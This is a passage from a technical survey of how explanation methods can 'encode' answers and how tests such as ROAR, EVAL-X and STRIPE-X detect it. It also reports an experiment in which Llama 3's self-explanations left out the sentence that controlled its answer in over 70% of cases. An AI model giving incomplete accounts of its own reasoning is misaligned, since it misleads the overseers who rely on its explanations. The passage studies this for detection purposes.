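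A selector can therefore pass the answer to the new classifier, as it can to a jointly trained predictor. In the three-bit example, a classifier trained on the bit $c$ points to learns that this bit matches $y$ 90% of the time. It predicts as well as a classifier with all three bits, so its score doesn't show that $c$ is missing. Puli and colleagues prove that FRESH can give an encoding explanation the best score, though they describe a version that predicts from the words left out. The three-bit example shows that the version that predicts from the kept words has the same problem.

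### Encoding as conditional dependence

Puli and colleagues give the first general definition of encoding. Let $v$ be a set of features and $x_v$ their values. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector keeps exactly this set and 0 otherwise. A selector encodes if, with some positive probability, it shows a set $v$ with values $a$ for which

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v=a,$$

which means that $y$ and $E_v$ are not independent given those values.

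For a selector to encode, the kept values must leave some doubt about whether it would keep this set, and resolving that doubt must change the odds of the outcome. Suppose the three-bit selector keeps $a$, and $a=1$. Given that value alone, the probability of $y=1$ is 0.7. Knowing that the selector chose $a$ reveals that $c=1$ and raises the probability to 0.9, so the selector encodes. If it also shows $c$, the kept values already determine the choice, so the selector does not encode.

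When there is no encoding, the probability of $y$ given the explanation equals its probability given the kept values, so a reader can ignore how the selector chose them. A selector that always keeps the same features never encodes. A selector that uses a pure noise input to choose between $a$ and $b$ doesn't encode either, because the choice gives no information about $y$. The definition is therefore slightly looser than the condition behind SUWR, which requires the choice to depend only on the kept values.

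The definition covers three forms of encoding that earlier work had described separately:

- The position of the kept feature can carry the answer. For example, a selector could show a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likelier.
- The selector can keep whatever best supports its prediction. In a review with a bad day and a film that was "not great", it could show "terrible", which describes the day, because that word is a stronger sign of a negative review.
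- The selector can hide a control-flow feature, such as the troponin result in the chest-pain example.

Encoding doesn't require a trained selector. Puli and colleagues construct an attention model that predicts the outcome correctly, but its highest attention weights leave out the control-flow feature.

### Weak and strong detection

A test weakly detects encoding if no explanation with encoding can reach the test's best score. It strongly detects encoding if every explanation without encoding scores higher than every explanation with it. ROAR and FRESH do not even weakly detect encoding.

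EVAL-X scores an explanation by

$$\text{EVAL-X}=\mathbb E\big[\log p(y\mid x_v)\big],$$

where $v$ is the set kept for each input and the probability ignores how the selector chose it. The predictor trained on random masks estimates this probability. The highest possible score is $\mathbb E[\log p(y\mid x)]$, and an explanation falls short of it by

$$\mathbb E\big[D\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_v)\big)\big].$$

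If the shortfall is zero, the kept values give the same prediction as the full input. Knowing which values were kept can't add anything to that prediction, so there is no encoding. EVAL-X is therefore a weak detector.

It isn't a strong one, because explanations are usually too short to reach the highest score. With one bit in the three-bit example, the selector that keeps $a$ if $c=1$ and $b$ otherwise scores

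$$0.9\log 0.7+0.1\log 0.3=-0.441\text{ nats}.$$

Always showing $c$ involves no encoding but scores only −0.693, and always showing $a$ scores −0.611. No other one-bit selector scores higher than −0.441. EVAL-X removes the part of the score that comes from the hidden value of $c$, so the result is below −0.325. But the selector's score still benefits from always showing the relevant bit, which it could only find by using $c$.

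The result also depends on using log probabilities. *Have We Learned to Explain?* mostly reports accuracy and the area under the ROC curve. In the example, someone who sees only the kept bit would guess that $y$ equals that bit and be right 90% of the time, the same accuracy as with all three bits. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish the encoding explanation from the best one. In simulations, Puli and colleagues found the same problem with both accuracy and the area under the ROC curve.

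Hsia and colleagues had already exploited these versions of EVAL-X on film reviews. Their selector took the predicted class and kept the words most typical of that class in the training data. It used no other information about the model.

| Words kept | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

The model was 92.5% accurate on the full reviews. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than ten percentage points as a sign of encoding, and the drop stayed within that limit when the selector chose ten words or more. Words typical of positive reviews are arguably evidence of a positive review, but this selector would have produced an equally convincing list of negative words if the model had classified the same review as negative.

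### Adding a penalty for encoding

STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues introduce, subtracts a measure of encoding from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[I(E_v;y\mid x_v=a)\big].$$

The last term is the conditional mutual information between the outcome and the choice of features, given the kept values. It is zero exactly when the selector does not encode. The user sets the weight $\alpha$.

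In the three-bit example, suppose the kept set is $a$, so that $E_v$ is 1 exactly when $c=1$. The value of $a$ alone gives 70:30 odds. Learning that $c=1$ changes them to 90:10, a divergence of 0.116 nats, and learning that $c=0$ changes them to 50:50, a divergence of 0.087 nats. The two values of $c$ are equally likely, so the penalty term is the average of the two divergences, 0.102 nats. The calculation for $b$ is the same.

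Under EVAL-X, the encoding selector scores 0.252 nats higher than the selector that always keeps $c$, so a weight above about 2.5 reverses their order. A weight above about 1.7 puts the encoding selector below the one that always keeps $a$. Puli and colleagues use a weight of 20 in all their experiments. All values in the table are in nats and assume perfectly estimated probabilities. The ROAR column shows how well the remaining bits predict $y$ after retraining, so lower is better.

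| What the selector keeps | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | Penalty term | STRIPE-X, weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the bit it points to | No | −0.693 | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| The bit $c$ points to, without $c$ | Yes | −0.693 | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.509 | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| $a$ if $y=1$ is likelier, otherwise $b$ | Yes | −0.325 | −0.611 | 0.286 | −6.33 |
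| Always $c$ | No | −0.509 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

ROAR rejects the selector that encodes the answer in the position of the features it selects, because the retrained model can infer the answer from where features were removed. But ROAR can't distinguish between the first two rows.

The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector uses the outcome's negative entropy, $-H(y)$, as a threshold. Without encoding, the EVAL-X score equals $-H(y)$ plus the information in the explanation, so it can't be below $-H(y)$. With encoding, a penalty with a large enough weight lowers the STRIPE-X score below $-H(y)$. A STRIPE-X score below this threshold therefore indicates encoding. For two equally likely outcomes, the threshold is −0.693.

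The required weight depends on the explanation. The proof guarantees detection when the weight exceeds $I(X;Y)$ divided by the penalty term. In the example, $I(X;Y)$ is 0.368 nats, so a weight of 20 guarantees detection only if the penalty term is above 0.018. A selector that encodes rarely or weakly could still go undetected.

Strong detection also ranks explanations in an order that some users will not want. Always showing $c$ gives the reader no information about the outcome, yet STRIPE-X ranks it above an explanation that shows the relevant bit every time. It therefore makes sense to use the dividing line to reject explanations that encode, and to rank the rest by EVAL-X. When all the good short explanations encode, it is usually better to allow one more feature.

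### Cats, dogs and a test of REAL-X

Puli and colleagues tested the three scores on images made of four patches. The two on the left were coloured, and each of the two on the right was a photo of a cat or a dog. The label came from the upper photo if the colour was blue and from the lower one if it was red. They trained the networks used to compute the scores on 8,000 images and tested on 10,000. The ROAR score here is the retrained model's loss, so higher is better in every column.

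| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photo it points to | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photo | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, depending on the predicted label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The single patch that best supports the prediction | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The photo the colour points to, without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

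The results match the theory. ROAR gives two encoding explanations the top score, and EVAL-X ranks the same two above the fixed photo. Only STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69.

The margins are smaller than they should be. If half the photos show dogs, perfect probabilities would give an EVAL-X score of 0 to the colour and its photo, which together determine the label, and −0.288 to the photo without the colour. With the learned predictor, the gap is only 0.07. The penalty term for the photo without the colour should be 0.216 nats, but the reported scores imply only 0.023. At that value, a weight below about 12 would have left this explanation above the dividing line, so the large weight of 20 partly compensates for a poor estimate.

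They also tested REAL-X, limiting its explanations to one feature in the simulations and one patch in the images. REAL-X showed the feature that the control-flow feature pointed to, but left out the control-flow feature itself, on at least 80% of the simulated inputs and on all of the images. STRIPE-X flagged encoding in both cases.

This qualifies the statement by Ellinson and colleagues that REAL-X avoids information leakage. REAL-X maximises the same quantity that EVAL-X measures, so it avoids encoding only when the explanation can include every feature it needs. This is consistent with its earlier success on the switch datasets, where the number of features was not limited in this way.

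### Explanations that depend on the label

EVAL-X can also give a misleadingly high score. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, study methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explain one class at a time. Using these methods to explain the recorded label gives them access to that label, so they can favour features that support it and leave out those that count against it. This problem, called label leakage, lies outside Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding, which assumes that the selector has access only to the input.

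In the three-bit example, the full input $a=0$, $b=1$, $c=1$ gives a recorded outcome of 1 a probability of only 0.1, while showing only $b$ raises it to 0.7. A selector that always picks the subset giving the recorded outcome the highest probability has an average EVAL-X score of −0.147 nats, compared with −0.325 for the full input. Jethani and colleagues prove that no explanation chosen without the label can exceed the full input's score on average, so a higher average score is a warning sign.

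One study tested ten explanation methods on three medical tasks: detecting a heart conduction disorder from electrocardiograms, grading eye disease from retinal photos, and predicting readmission from hospital discharge summaries. An EVAL-X predictor received each method's top 1% of features, then the top 2%, and so on, and the study recorded the log probability the predictor assigned to the correct label. When the methods explained the recorded label, many of them scored higher with a subset of features than with the full input on all three tasks.

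Explanations of the predicted class avoid label leakage, but they can still make that class look too certain. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a discharge summary with the phrase "denies chest pain". An explanation that leaves out "denies" could make a patient with a 55% chance of readmission appear to have an 80% chance.

Their alternative, SHAP-KL, takes all the classes into account. It values a set of features by how close the prediction from that set is to the prediction from all the features:

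$$\text{value}(S)=-D\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_S)\big).$$

Each feature's score is its Shapley value for this quantity. A faster version, FastSHAP-KL, trains a network to predict these scores.

The table shows the average log probability over all subset sizes when the class-based methods explain the predicted class. Higher is better.

| Task | Best method that uses all classes | Best method that explains the predicted class |
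|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | −0.068 (REAL-X) | −0.069 (Grad-CAM) |
| Retinal photos | −1.400 (FastSHAP-KL) | −1.443 (integrated gradients) |
| Discharge summaries | −0.618 (SHAP-KL) | −0.614 (LIME and a SHAP variant) |

The only clear difference is on the retinal photos. The theory favours methods that use all the classes, but none of the ones tested maximises this score directly. For an ordinary user, choosing which class to explain without looking at the recorded label matters more than choosing between the best methods in each group.

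A single ranking of features can't always give the best subset of every size. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ together determine the outcome but reveal little separately, while $x_3$ alone almost determines it. The best single feature is $x_3$, but the best pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$, so no ranking can have both the best feature first and the best pair in its top two places.

### Errors in the learned predictor

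The proofs about EVAL-X and STRIPE-X assume perfect probabilities for every subset of features. A real predictor has to learn these probabilities, and a selector can exploit its mistakes. In an extreme example from Puli and colleagues, the outcome $y$ is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and two further inputs are noise. Suppose the predictor wrongly predicts $y=1$ whenever it is given only one of the noise inputs, and $y=0$ whenever it is given only the other. A selector can then get the best possible score by showing whichever noise input produces the correct prediction.

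Hsia and colleagues did something similar with real reviews. With access to the EVAL-X predictor, they could search for a single word that made it output the class they wanted, and the predictor's accuracy matched the model's exactly. Without access, they trained four predictors of the same kind and kept the words most of them agreed on. With 100 words chosen this way, the real EVAL-X predictor reached 91.0% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for the model.

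The test in *Have We Learned to Explain?* is particularly weak for short explanations. Its random masks keep half the features on average, so a mask over 49 patches keeps four or fewer only about once in 2.4 billion draws. The predictor never trains on anything like a four-patch explanation, so its probabilities for one are extrapolations. Drawing the number of features first, and then the features, would train the predictor on short explanations much more often.

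Jethani and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the size of the errors. A method that doesn't use the recorded label can't beat the full input on average, so any excess must come from the predictor or from chance in the test data. In their tests, FastSHAP-KL on the retinal photos and SHAP-KL on the discharge summaries slightly exceeded this limit. The methods that did use the label exceeded it by more, and the researchers conclude that leakage caused most of that larger excess. They also checked that the predictor matched the original model on full inputs, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy on small subsets.

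Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test explanations without a learned predictor. They read each feature's effect from the explanation, add up the effects, and check how well the sum reproduces the model's output on new data. They found that some widely used quality scores were better for a deliberately damaged explanation than for an intact one.

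The test suits explanations that assign each feature a separate effect, but an explanation can't score higher by showing how features interact. In the three-bit example, the best sum of separate effects gives $a$ and $b$ equal influence and $c$ none. This sum matches the model when $a$ and $b$ agree and gives 50:50 odds when they differ. An explanation could therefore get the best score among such sums without mentioning $c$, the control-flow feature.

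### Language models that explain their own answers

STRIPE-X applies to any method that selects parts of an input, including a language model asked to name the words behind its answer. Puli and colleagues tested Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 on 10,000 artificial reviews. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. A second sentence was either a confirmation of this or an instruction to swap the adjectives, so it served as a control-flow feature, like $c$.

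Llama 3 had to classify the sentiment about the film and select the words that mattered. Puli and colleagues used fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an older language model, to score Llama 3's five most common kinds of selection, which covered 8,136 reviews. The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and the penalty term was 0.114 nats. With a weight of 20 on the penalty, the STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the dividing line of −0.69. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

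Llama 3's instructions were to include all the words it had looked at but also to use as few words as possible, and this conflict may partly explain the omission. The experiment also used a single prompt and reviews designed to contain a switch, so the 70% isn't an estimate of how often language models encode in general.

Newer models have done better on a different test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answers to similar inputs. The explanations helped for every model tested, raising the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but proprietary models showed no clear trend with size, and more reasoning helped little.

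These results are compatible with those for Llama 3. An explanation that names only the film's adjective helps someone predict the effect of changing that adjective, but not the effect of changing the second sentence. A prediction test reveals this omission only if some of its new inputs change the control-flow feature.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether tests built for selected features suit a language model's explanations of its own answers. It objects to removing the words a model names and checking whether its answer changes. A language model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input, and small changes to a prompt can change its answer for unrelated reasons. Repeated runs on unchanged inputs would show how much of the difference is noise, but the shortened text would still be unnatural.

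*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to give better one-word explanations, using influential words found by a feature attribution method as examples. For a review like those given to Llama 3, one word can't include both the relevant adjective and the instruction to swap, so even well-chosen examples would leave out something the prediction depends on.

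Most explanations from language models are free text, with no fixed list of features to keep or hide. Puli and colleagues left this case for later work. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) study it for step-by-step reasoning and for justifications written after the answer. They evaluate whether an explanation is sufficient under the model's own beliefs about inputs, which doesn't require dividing the text into kept and hidden words.
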